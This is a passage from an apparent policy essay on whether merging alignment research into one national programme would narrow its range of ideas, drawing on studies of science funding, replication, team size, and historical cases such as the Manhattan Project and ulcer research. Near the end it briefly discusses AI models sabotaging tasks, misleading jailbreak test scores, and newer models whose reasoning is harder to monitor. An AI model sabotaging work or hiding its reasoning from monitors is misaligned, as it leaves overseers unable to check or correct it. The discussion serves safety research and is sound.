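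HHMI didn't choose its scientists at random, so some of them may have been about to do their best work anyway. HHMI also gave them prestige and regular contact with other leading scientists, and could have helped them attract better students. The comparison covers all the funding terms together, so it can't show which one mattered most.

The results still suggest that the terms of funding matter separately from the number of funders. HHMI was spending almost $700 million a year, and the NIH had an annual budget of $28.4 billion. Both were large central institutions, but HHMI encouraged scientists to explore, while the NIH encouraged them to play it safe. A single national funder of alignment research could offer HHMI's terms.

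The funder would also have to keep its promises. In a model by Manso, on which the study builds, funders get more exploration if they commit in advance not to drop people after poor early results, even when dropping them would look sensible at the time. If a funder breaks that promise, it helps researchers to have another one to turn to. Having two funders with different rules also made this study possible, though a merged programme could still make such comparisons by offering two kinds of grant.

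### Independent teams and reliable findings

Researchers who trust a false result may give up on a better approach, so the range of ideas they explore depends partly on how well they check one another's work. Suppose each team that tests a false claim has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. If three teams' errors are independent, the chance that all three confirm the claim is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three use the same faulty method, the chance stays close to 20%, so the second and third tests add almost no information.

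In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) looked for this pattern in biomedicine. They collected 51,292 published claims that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular human gene, and checked each against a large set of experiments performed by robots, so that earlier papers and scientists' reputations couldn't influence the results. The experiments matched the claimed direction 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Among effects that were consistent across experimental conditions, the figure was 60%.

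Danchev and colleagues studied 2,493 claims that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the robots' experiments. They measured how centralised the research community behind each claim was, using a number that is 0 when every author has written the same number of papers about the claim and rises as a few authors account for more of them. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times the odds for claims from the least centralised. For example, if 70% of claims from the least centralised communities replicated, only about 46% from the most centralised would.

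Claims that a centralised community had studied many times were about as likely to replicate as claims that appeared in a single paper, so more papers didn't make up for a lack of independence. Two papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for papers by separate teams. Claims were also more likely to replicate when the supporting papers used different methods or drew on different earlier research.

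This study can't establish that centralisation caused the failures, because some claims may be hard to test, which would both discourage new teams and make the published results less reliable. The robots' experiments are also an imperfect standard, since only 41% of the effects were consistent across conditions. But the size of the difference, and the near-perfect agreement among papers with shared authors, make it plausible that independence between teams affects how reliable their results are.

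"Centralised" here means that a few people write most of the papers about one drug and one gene, whoever employs or funds them. A field with dozens of employers could be centralised in this sense, and one national project could avoid centralisation by using separate teams for important checks, as the Event Horizon Telescope project did. Using separate teams would make the project somewhat less efficient, because people who have worked together before tend to produce more. Danchev and colleagues acknowledge that some undertakings, such as the Human Genome Project, need some centralisation.

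### Ideas that stay within one circle

In the early 2000s, Piero Anversa and collaborators reported that stem cells could repair damaged heart muscle. Their work drew great attention, and Anversa held influential positions on journal boards and grant panels. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. The scandal hurt researchers who had studied heart repair more carefully.

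Kang, Danziger and colleagues asked in *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) whether less extreme versions of this story are common. They tracked 28,504 biomedical subfields covering about 1.9 million papers. They counted a subfield as collapsed if its citations fell unusually sharply over two years and didn't recover, and 4,480 subfields met that definition. They also measured how far each subfield's ideas had spread, both to distant topics and to scientists with no close connection to the original authors.

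A subfield whose ideas had stayed within a close social circle was more likely to collapse. The odds of collapse were 74% higher for a subfield one standard deviation below the average social spread than for one a standard deviation above it. The same comparison for spread across topics gives odds about 50% higher. Collapses are rare, at about one per 290 subfield-years in the data, so low spread is a warning sign but not a reliable forecast.

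Kang and colleagues also found more collapses in subfields where star scientists had written a larger share of the papers, and where more NIH money went to the stars' collaborators. Both findings are correlations. The study drew its original list of subfields from papers by stars, so it compares subfields with more and less star influence but includes none without any. A fall in citations doesn't prove that an idea was wrong, because researchers also stop citing work on a problem once they have solved it.

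These results complicate the case for keeping teams apart. Zollman's simulations suggest that isolation can protect a group's good idea from early bad luck, but in these results the ideas that stayed within one circle were the fragile ones. Both can be true if ideas need different conditions at different stages. Kang and colleagues suggest that small, close-knit groups may be crucial for starting risky projects. Later, an idea needs testing by people who don't share the group's assumptions or equipment, and such people would be harder to find if one programme employed everyone in the field.

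Funders were slow to react when a subfield collapsed. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields went on to receive new grants, with a median of six by the end of 2019. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* reports that new funding peaked about seven years before a collapse and declined more slowly after the collapse than before it. Some of this money may have kept worthwhile ideas alive while they were unfashionable, but the data don't distinguish those cases from waste.

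### Team size and a disputed measure

Much of the research on team size relies on a score called the disruption index. It measures whether later researchers who cite a paper also cite the work it built on:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. If 60 papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the references, D is 0.4. A paper that makes earlier work unnecessary scores close to 1, and a paper that develops earlier work, so that people cite the two together, scores close to −1.

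Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, calculated a disruption score for more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The final version appeared in 2019 and covered 65 million, according to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019). For research papers, disruption fell by 70% as teams grew from one person to fifty. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption.

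When Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlled for subject, about two-thirds of the effect remained. So unconventional people's preference for small teams doesn't fully explain the result. But the same person may form a small team to try an odd idea and join a large team to develop a proven idea, in which case the type of project determines the team's size.

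Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the finding comes largely from a flaw in the index. Larger teams list more references, so later papers have more chances to cite at least one of them. Suppose the paper in the example above had listed extra references. If 20 of the 60 papers counted as citing it alone also cited one of these, and another 30 papers cited only the extra references, F and B would both be 40 and R would be 50. The score would drop from 0.4 to 0, although the discovery was the same.

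To remove this effect, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the reference lists were about as long as those in solo-authored papers. Disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a new score, which compares a paper with one of its references at a time and averages the results. Across 47 million papers, the average score rose from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new score was much better than the old one at picking out famous work, such as papers that won Nobel prizes.

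A reply, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), appeared the same month and shares an author with the original study. Lin and colleagues show that the new score favours papers with many more citations than their references. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper and 100 cite one of its references. If all 100 also cite the paper, the score for that reference is 0.8. If none of them do, it is 0.91. So the score is high whether the paper developed the earlier work or replaced it.

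This weakens the test on famous papers, because prize-winning work is usually heavily cited. It might also explain some of the rise with team size, since larger teams' papers tend to get somewhat more citations. One Nobel-winning paper extended another team's recent discovery in rubidium atoms to sodium atoms. It scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits a paper that extends earlier work, but 0.61 on the new one.

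Lin and colleagues also analysed 9.4 million articles and found that teams were more likely than solo authors to write strongly developmental papers (those with the lowest 5% of disruption scores), even when their reference lists were equally long. This result doesn't show that small teams write more of the highly disruptive papers when list length is equal. The dispute is unresolved, and neither side has shown that changing a team's size would change the kind of work it does, so an argument about consolidation shouldn't depend on either side's claim.

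Wu and colleagues also compared the earlier work that teams drew on, which is more relevant to the range of ideas than the disruption index is. Large teams mostly built on recent, popular work, while solo authors and small teams were more likely to draw on older and less popular work. If team size causes this difference, a field that moved entirely to large teams would revisit fewer neglected ideas.

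Keeping teams small may not be enough to produce disruptive work. Among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may be too cautious, that applicants may write proposals to suit them, or that teams may feel bound to the plan they submitted. This comparison relies on the disputed disruption index, but it fits the HHMI result, in which scientists explored more when they didn't have to follow a plan.

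Consolidation also doesn't have to make teams larger, since one employer can have hundreds of teams of three. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* describes access to observing time as the way astronomy supports small-team science. Shared computing could do the same for alignment research. Wu and colleagues' findings on team size may not apply to alignment, because computer science was one of the few areas where the pattern didn't consistently hold. Computer scientists publish many of their main results in conference papers, which the data left out.

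### Hierarchical teams and crowded fields

How a team divides authority may matter as much as its size. In *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) estimated the share of each team's members who played leading roles, so a team of ten with two leaders has a ratio of 0.2. They extended the estimate to about 16.4 million papers that didn't state what each team member had done.

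Xu and colleagues found that hierarchical teams, which have few leaders, produced less novel work than flat teams and more often developed existing ideas. Their papers gained more citations in the short term but had less influence in the long term. The people at the top published more, and those below them published less. The same differences appeared when Xu and colleagues compared the same person's work in flat and hierarchical teams of equal size.

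That comparison rules out explanations based on team size or on fixed differences between people, but scientists may organise risky projects differently from routine ones, which could also explain the result. The estimated roles may also contain errors. A national project could let many of its researchers lead their own work, or it could have a handful of leaders decide what everyone else does. If hierarchy does reduce novelty, relying on a handful of leaders would narrow the range of ideas more than the merger itself would.

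A national project might also bring a lot of new money and people into the field. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Chu and Evans studied the effects of such growth. According to *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, a personal essay by an immunologist, they analysed 90 million papers and found that progress doesn't keep pace with investment. As a field produces more papers, each new one is less likely to attract wide attention, and the ideas that everyone already cites become harder to challenge.

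This is another correlation, and citations may exaggerate the problem, since researchers can use a new idea while still citing the classic papers out of habit. The finding is also about growth, and merging ten organisations without hiring anyone would leave the field the same size. New ideas could become harder to notice if the organisations stayed separate and each hired a thousand people. A central programme that expanded the field quickly could counter this by paying some people to read and test work that few others had cited.

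## What historical cases show

The history of a single episode can show who kept an unpopular idea alive and why everyone else dropped it, which publication data averaged over thousands of fields rarely do. One such episode is the research on stomach ulcers, which nobody directed and which philosophers often use to illustrate the danger of too much communication. In other cases the US government was in charge. It directed the building of the atomic bomb and the search for Covid-19 vaccines, and its navy gave one kind of nuclear reactor a long head start.

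### The study that misled ulcer researchers

A peptic ulcer is a sore in the stomach or the duodenum, just below it. In the usual account, doctors had been investigating bacteria and excess acid as possible causes since the 19th century. In 1954, Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings. Other researchers gave up on bacteria and spent the next three decades on acid. But Palmer had used a stain unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria, one of which turned out to be the main cause of ulcers.

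The case of the bacterial theory of ulcers looks exactly like the Zollman effect. Palmer's result was misleading, everyone saw it, and nobody kept collecting the evidence that would have corrected it. Zollman described the case this way in 2010 and suggested that the bacterial theory might have won sooner if fewer people had read Palmer's study or found it convincing.

The idea came back by accident, as Thagard (1997) describes in *Ulcers and Bacteria I*. In 1979, Robin Warren, a pathologist at a hospital in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample during routine work. His colleagues were sceptical, but the head of gastroenterology suggested that a trainee, Barry Marshall, help investigate. About thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because of faulty incubators. In April 1982, a culture stayed in the incubator for five days instead of the usual two because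 of a long Easter weekend, and colonies appeared. In a study of 100 patients, all 13 with duodenal ulcers had the bacteria.

A conference that accepted 59 of 67 submissions turned down Marshall's report. But sceptics could test the idea by giving patients drugs that kill the bacteria and seeing whether the ulcers healed. One combination of drugs cleared the infection in 80% of patients, and clearing it cured about 90% of duodenal ulcers. A US government panel recommended antibiotics in 1994. No funder or planner had protected the bacterial idea. Because the first experiments were cheap, it needed only a curious pathologist and a helpful head of department.

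### What doctors were writing before 1954

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether anyone was still working on bacteria when Palmer's study appeared. They searched PubMed for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers and analysed 162 of the 184 they found. A program searched each paper for "bacter" and "spiroch" (spirochetes are spiral bacteria), and the researchers read every matching passage.

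Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 contained the string "acid". One of the four reported a search for bacteria in patients during operations, and the other three only listed them among many possible factors.

The comparison with "acid" is slightly unfair, because a paper can mention stomach acid without blaming it for ulcers. The count of four papers is stronger evidence, because if bacteria had been one of two leading explanations, far more than 2.5% of papers about causes would have mentioned them.

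Radomski and colleagues also searched PubMed's records for all papers on peptic ulcers. A word beginning with "bacter" appeared in 10 of 2,579 records from 1943 to 1953 and in 13 of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964, about 0.4% in both periods, so there is no sign of a drop after Palmer. Most of the ten earlier papers weren't about the bacterial theory. Some dealt with infections after an ulcer had perforated, for example.

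Palmer can't have led researchers to abandon a theory that they had already abandoned. Radomski and colleagues describe several developments that might explain the earlier decline:

- Two researchers had blamed particular bacteria early in the century, but others couldn't reproduce their results. One of them, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection started in the mouth and recommended removing the infected tissue, which was dangerous and impractical.
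- From 1943, surgeons treated ulcers by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. The operation worked well enough to remain the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.
- Ulcers became very common among soldiers in the Second World War, and many doctors blamed stress or an "ulcer personality".
- Researchers increasingly thought that ulcers had several causes at once, so they weren't choosing between acid and bacteria.

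The search covers only papers in English, most of them American, and PubMed lists few papers from 1943 and 1944. Software assigned the subject labels for 80 of the papers, so the search may have missed some relevant ones. Old citation records are too sparse to show how many people cited Palmer. A historian could still find evidence of an active group in papers in other languages or in rejected grant applications. But the usual story requires a popular theory in the early 1950s, and supporters of that story have not produced evidence of one.

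### Whether another example exists

According to Radomski and colleagues, a replacement case would have to meet two conditions. A community must have worked on a better theory and then dropped it, and it must have done so mainly because misleading results spread widely, rather than because of dogmatism or bias. They name continental drift and Mendel's genetics as prominent cases of good ideas that scientists neglected or abandoned too early, but think neither meets the second condition.

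They suggest two reasons why such cases are rare. When many people read a flawed study, more of them can notice the flaw. And scientists who disagree about a result usually split into camps, so work on both theories continues. Borg and colleagues' simulated researchers answer criticism of their theories, which makes them more like these scientists than Zollman's agents are.

Examples may also be hard to find because historians can list only the mistakes that were later recognized. If a real community permanently dropped a better method, as in Zollman's model, everyone would still believe that the worse method was better. The ulcer case is famous only because Warren and Marshall reversed it. The lack of examples is therefore weaker evidence that the effect is rare than it seems, though it is not evidence that the effect occurs either.

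Zollman's mechanism might also have operated earlier in ulcer research. The first bacterial studies implicated the wrong microbes, and their failure may have discredited the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Radomski and colleagues' data start in 1943, too late to test this.

The error was real, whatever caused it. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s, and that researchers communicated too little rather than too much. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and stressed the importance of a silver stain for detecting them. Palmer cited their paper but used a different stain. If more people had known about the silver stain, somebody might have challenged Palmer's result.

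Radomski and colleagues don't dismiss the models. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible and suggest where to look for it, but they think its results remain exploratory until someone finds the mechanism at work in real science. They also think the danger of too much communication is still an open question for science policy. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman take a somewhat different view, defending simulation as a core method of philosophy. The ulcer case now supports a more modest point about consolidation, which is that a field with many independent doctors and hospitals can neglect a good idea for decades without anyone ordering it to.

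### Several routes to an atomic bomb

Proposals like Hammond's borrow the name of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The project had one military head, General Leslie Groves, but pursued more than one approach. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) uses published histories to trace how the project's leaders handled the alternatives.

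The Manhattan Project's scientists started with very little knowledge. In October 1942, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissile material a bomb would need. They thought their figure was right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared this to catering for between ten and a thousand guests.

The Manhattan Project pursued two materials that might sustain the chain reaction needed for a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium is easier to separate but has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and scientists had discovered it only in 1941. The project also built two kinds of plant for separating uranium, one using electromagnetic fields and one using gas. James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, had warned that by dropping a method early they might be "betting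 on the slower horse unconsciously".

The laboratory at Los Alamos, under Robert Oppenheimer, worked on three weapon designs with different priorities:

| Design | How it works | Status in 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Gun | Fires one piece of material into another | First priority |
| Implosion | Uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides | A small group, as a backup |
| Fusion bomb | Uses a fission bomb to start a fusion reaction | A smaller group, for the long term |

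By the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project was close to failure. Neither uranium plant was producing what its designers had expected. The first plutonium from a reactor underwent spontaneous fission five times as often as earlier samples, so a gun-type plutonium bomb would start its reaction too soon and fizzle. As Lenfle describes it, the project had no workable design for a plutonium bomb and not enough enriched uranium for the gun design.

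In July, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion in two weeks, which was possible because the small backup group had already made important discoveries. Even then, he kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun. He told Groves that for the next month they should be able to restart that work without losing more than a month, in case they had misread the measurements.

Lenfle thinks that a method from outside the project, combined with the project's own methods, very probably saved the uranium route. The project's leaders had rejected thermal diffusion, which separates uranium isotopes using differences in temperature, as less promising. But Philip Abelson had continued to develop it independently for the US Navy. In June 1944, Oppenheimer suggested using it to enrich uranium slightly and then feeding that uranium into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor 90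 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's equipment. By April 1945, uranium was passing through all three processes in sequence.

Implosion and thermal diffusion survived for different reasons. Groves and Oppenheimer deliberately protected implosion, which supports the idea that one organisation can pursue several approaches. Thermal diffusion survived because the Navy, which had its own reasons and money, kept working on it after the Manhattan Project had rejected it. If the Manhattan Project had absorbed the Navy's research in 1942 and applied its own priorities, the method might not have been available two years later.

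Lenfle considers powerful central management essential to this strategy, because somebody had to understand all the approaches, compare their progress and move people between them. In the 1950s, economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, criticised the Air Force for centralising its research too much and argued for running several development efforts at once. One of them, Richard Nelson, used the atomic bomb as an example. The two views are compatible, since a central manager can run several efforts, but the economists worried that central managers often choose one design too soon.

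RAND's researchers also concluded that there was little to gain from more than three or four parallel efforts. How much another effort adds depends on how likely each one is to work. If each has an independent 50% chance, a second effort raises the chance of at least one success by 25 percentage points and a fifth by only about 3. If each has a 10% chance, the second adds 9 points and the fifth still adds almost 7. A project with no promising approach therefore has more reason to try many.

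The Manhattan Project resembled alignment research in its underdeveloped theory, time pressure and many unforeseeable problems, but it differed in how people recognised success. Engineers could measure how enriched a batch of uranium was and how often plutonium underwent spontaneous fission. When they detonated an implosion device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, they knew that the design worked.

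### Secrecy between sections

The Manhattan Project involved more than 600,000 people over its lifetime, according to *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021). Managers hid its purpose from most of them. Many found out only when President Truman announced on the radio that the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

At Los Alamos, by contrast, scientists insisted on knowing how their work fitted with everyone else's. They held a weekly colloquium for all staff and encouraged meetings between specialised groups. Groves accepted the colloquium, though he thought it helped morale more than it spread information. The project let scientists in its design laboratory work in close contact, but strictly limited what most people elsewhere knew.

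In simulations of semi-isolated teams, the arrangement that did best allowed ideas to reach every team. In the Manhattan Project, however, what people knew depended largely on their rank, and Groves and Oppenheimer were among the few who could see the whole effort. A worker who doesn't know the goal can't suggest another way to reach it. Similarly, only someone who knew about both the Navy's process and the struggling uranium plants could see that the process could feed the plants. When only a few people have that knowledge, the range of ideas depends heavily on what they notice.

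Borpujari argues that the project reduced this harm through "open secrecy", in which managers admitted that a secret existed or revealed part of it. People could then feel included and exchange useful knowledge without learning everything. That may be a sensible compromise for a national alignment project that has to protect its models from theft. But Borpujari chose the case to study how secrecy can succeed, and we can't tell from the project's success how many useful suggestions its secrecy prevented.

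### Eight vaccines on four technologies

In 2020, the US government set up Operation Warp Speed to produce a Covid-19 vaccine quickly. Moncef Slaoui, its chief scientific adviser, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that the team decided on the first day to use four technologies and seek two vaccines for each, as a hedge against failure, delay and poor execution.

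The programme chose the four technologies before anyone knew which would work. General Gustave Perna, who ran its operations, listed them in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021). One was messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making a viral protein, and another was a vaccine made from the protein itself. The other two used live viruses as carriers, one able to reproduce in the body and one not. Developers also had to show that they could make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

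An example shows why the variety of technologies mattered more than the number of vaccines. Suppose each technology has a 60% chance of working against the virus, and each vaccine that uses a working technology has a 70% chance of succeeding.

| Vaccines in development | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Eight on one technology | 60% |
| One on each of four technologies | 89% |
| Two on each of four technologies | 96% |

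Eight vaccines on one technology would all fail if the technology didn't work. Four vaccines, each on a different technology, are much less likely to all fail, and adding a second vaccine on each technology protects against a mistake by one developer. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the four technologies succeed or fail independently. In reality, a fast-mutating virus could have defeated all four.

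*Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (Slaoui and Hepburn, 2020) gives speed as another reason for the parallel work, since working in parallel raised the chance of delivering 300 million doses in the first half of 2021. Before the end of 2020, trials had found the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines more than 90% effective (Simunaci, *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*). Both used messenger RNA, which had never produced an approved vaccine, so a planner that backed only the technology with the longest record would not have funded them.

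Operation Warp Speed selected, funded and coordinated work by separate vaccine developers rather than putting their scientists into one organisation, so it is better evidence for a central funder with a varied portfolio than for a merger. It also limited variety by excluding vaccines that didn't use one of four chosen technologies or were hard to manufacture in bulk, however good the science behind them.

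These limits made sense because the planners knew what they needed and could test for it. Researchers give a vaccine to some volunteers but not others and compare how many in each group fall ill. The virus was spreading so widely in 2020 that trials could produce an answer in months. Alignment researchers have no comparable test for systems that don't exist yet. They also have no equivalent of the earlier work on messenger RNA vaccines. Slaoui said that about 99% of such a vaccine stays the same whichever disease it targets.

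### How one kind of reactor got ahead

A light-water reactor uses ordinary water to carry heat away from its core. Most of the world's nuclear power plants now use this design, but engineers had several serious alternatives in the early years. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors at first seemed likely to dominate.

Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the dominance of light water reactors as technological lock-in. The US Navy had adopted the design early and spent heavily on developing it for submarines, so it already had a long lead when electricity companies began to want reactors. Cowan considers light water inferior to other designs and argues that it won because a technology improves as people use it.

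Suppose each doubling in the number of plants cuts a design's cost by 10%. The first plant costs 100 with design A and 90 with design B, so B is better. But a navy has already paid for eight A plants, which brings A's cost down to about 73. A company that needs one plant will choose A, since a B plant would still cost 90. Eight B plants would bring B's cost down to about 66, but no single buyer has a reason to pay for the first few.

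Every buyer in this example correctly chooses the cheaper plant, with no misleading data, yet the industry ends up with the worse design. This resembles a local optimum more than the unlucky batch in a bandit model, and better communication wouldn't fix it. Someone would have to pay for several plants that looked like bad purchases.

The people involved also carried the design from military to civilian use. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team adapted an aircraft carrier reactor for the first American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. Milton Shaw led the work, which took less than four years. In 1964, Shaw became director of the government's reactor development division, which put him in a position to judge the competitors of the light-water design he had made succeed.

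Companies then ordered plants faster than anyone could learn from them. Two manufacturers sold 14 plants at fixed prices and lost a lot of money. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), those low prices led other buyers to underestimate what a plant would cost. Most of the plants in the study were ordered before the earliest commercial ones had produced real figures for construction and operation. As a result, competition between the manufacturers wasn't a fair test of their designs and did little to distinguish between them.

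Writers disagree about whether light water reactors were inferior. An article in Breakthrough Journal says American companies had little reason to struggle with a new type of reactor in the 1960s and 1970s because they were building conventional plants at competitive prices, with proven technology and established suppliers. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* argues that decades of later operation justified much of the early technical optimism.

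The first point is consistent with Cowan's account, since a head start provides proven technology and established suppliers. The second is a better objection, because if light water turned out well, its dominance may have done little harm. But good results from one design can't show what the others would have achieved with the same money and practice, so this part of the dispute may never be settled.

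The reactor case resembles alignment research more closely than the bomb or the vaccines do in one respect, which is that people had to choose before they had the evidence that mattered. The Navy chose a reactor to suit submarines, and that wasn't necessarily the best design for power stations. Similarly, an alignment method that suits today's products may not be the best one for much more capable systems, and by the time those systems exist, its users may have built their tools, training and careers around it. A large central customer can give one approach this kind of lead without banning any alternative.

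### Famous successes and testable goals

People remember the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed because they worked. Suppose governments run 20 programmes that each back several approaches and 20 that each back only one, and five of each kind succeed. Backing several approaches has made no difference to the success rate, but a historian who studies only the five famous successes from the first group will find several approaches in every case and may conclude that they caused the success.

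The Manhattan Project was also unusual in having the president's full support and almost unlimited resources, so its leaders seldom had to end one approach to pay for another. Lenfle notes that highly innovative projects are often confidential, which makes ordinary cases hard to study. A fair comparison would need records of central programmes that tried several approaches and failed, and of others that dropped all but one approach too early.

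The usual advice about parallel work also assumes that managers can eventually tell which approach is best. Pich, Loch and De Meyer (2002) summarise the advice in *On Uncertainty, Ambiguity, and Complexity in Project Management* as pursuing several solutions and choosing between them once their outcomes can be seen. In the Manhattan Project, leaders could even combine rival uranium processes, because all of them produced the same substance and engineers could measure its quality at every stage.

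Without an agreed test, a manager has weaker evidence for deciding when to end an approach. Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun because of repeated measurements, and still allowed a month in case they were wrong. The head of an alignment project might have only the opinions of experts who favour different approaches, or scores on a test that may not predict how a more capable system will behave. The project would therefore have reason to keep its alternatives going for much longer than a month.

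## How the findings apply to alignment research

Consolidation cannot remove more variety than alignment research has now, and the field is already more concentrated than its dozens of groups would suggest. Perhaps half of the people work at AI companies on one broad kind of method, and one philanthropic funder pays for much of the rest.

### Who does the work and who pays for it

Estimates of the field's size depend on what counts as alignment research. A September 2025 list of organisations known for technical AI safety came to about 620 full-time staff at 68 active organisations, only 85 of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment" alone, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs. Most of them belong to the company teams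 that turn a raw model into a product. Training a chatbot to be honest is alignment research under one definition and product development under another, so both estimates could be roughly right.

Other approaches have far fewer people. The September list had eight people at three active organisations working on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would form goals and make decisions. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on removing dangerous knowledge from trained models. These figures are rough because Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry.

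Published papers show a similar imbalance. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%. These shares work out to about six agent foundations papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the share fell because other safety research grew much faster. Conference papers also leave out much of the theory, which often appears only on online forums.

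Newcomers may not restore the diversity of ideas. AI safety fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, more than three times the number on the September list. If they train mainly with existing groups, they will resemble the newcomers in Sakamoto's closed field, who start with the ideas of the laboratory that taught them.

Funding from outside the companies comes largely from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Only part of this pays for alignment research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the funder's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight at about $12 million. Coefficient Giving also funded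 Arb Research's survey and is Transformer's main backer, so some of the information about the field depends on its money.

In July 2026 a single nonprofit, Resolution, received a grant of more than 13 times that amount. Resolution was founded in June and is led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant is Coefficient Giving's largest ever for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is certain and another $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing the work needs. Coefficient Giving is the only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to find others. Resolution will also pass a small part of the money on to outside researchers.

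Britain's Alignment Project spread a smaller sum much more widely. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million fund (about $36 million) with 15 partners. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. Grantees include economists designing rules and incentives for AI systems, and Stanford researchers trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. One selection process can evidently choose a varied set of projects, but when it stops, applicants lose access to all the pooled money at once. UK AISI had announced a second round for summer 2026 but later changed its plans.

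### Whether early agreement is a danger here

In the bandit models, agreeing early on a method is most dangerous when methods are hard to tell apart, results are noisy and few people are trying each method. How far alignment research meets the first two conditions depends on the fault a method is meant to prevent. Flattery is common, so a small test will show which of two methods reduces it more, but sabotage may be too rare for a test of that size to show a difference.

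Suppose a model trained with method A sabotages one task in 10,000, and a model trained with method B sabotages one in 20,000. If researchers test each method 10,000 times, B has an 18% chance of looking worse than A, even though it is twice as safe, and a 35% chance of a tie. After a million tests of each, B will almost certainly look better. AI agents can run tests in large numbers, which may take alignment out of the dangerous range for any fault that researchers know how to provoke. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for future systems.

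The number of groups is better known, but the total is misleading because a large field protects only the approaches that many of its members use. An approach with eight people is vulnerable even if hundreds of researchers work on something else. If one or two of its groups close after a disappointing year, nobody may be left to produce the evidence that would revive it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the largest agent foundations group on the September list, stopped this research in 2024.

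The groups also have more in common than their number suggests. They use the same few families of models and apply to the same funder, and Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. Automated scores are easy to produce and repeatable, but everyone who uses them will miss whatever they don't measure. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities, so a method that failed those communities in particular could look successful throughout this literature.

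Good scores can also be misleading, as they were when Anthropic's automated researchers worked on jailbreaks. Most of the field's comparisons depend on the guess that today's scores predict the behaviour of much more capable systems.

Alignment also differs from the bandit models in that a method's success rate can change. Developers often check on an AI model by reading its written reasoning. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. In Zollman's models, a community that has correctly agreed on the better method can safely stop testing others. Alignment researchers can't, because the best method for one generation of AI models may not be the best for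 the next, so someone has to maintain the alternatives and retest them.

### A possible case in interpretability

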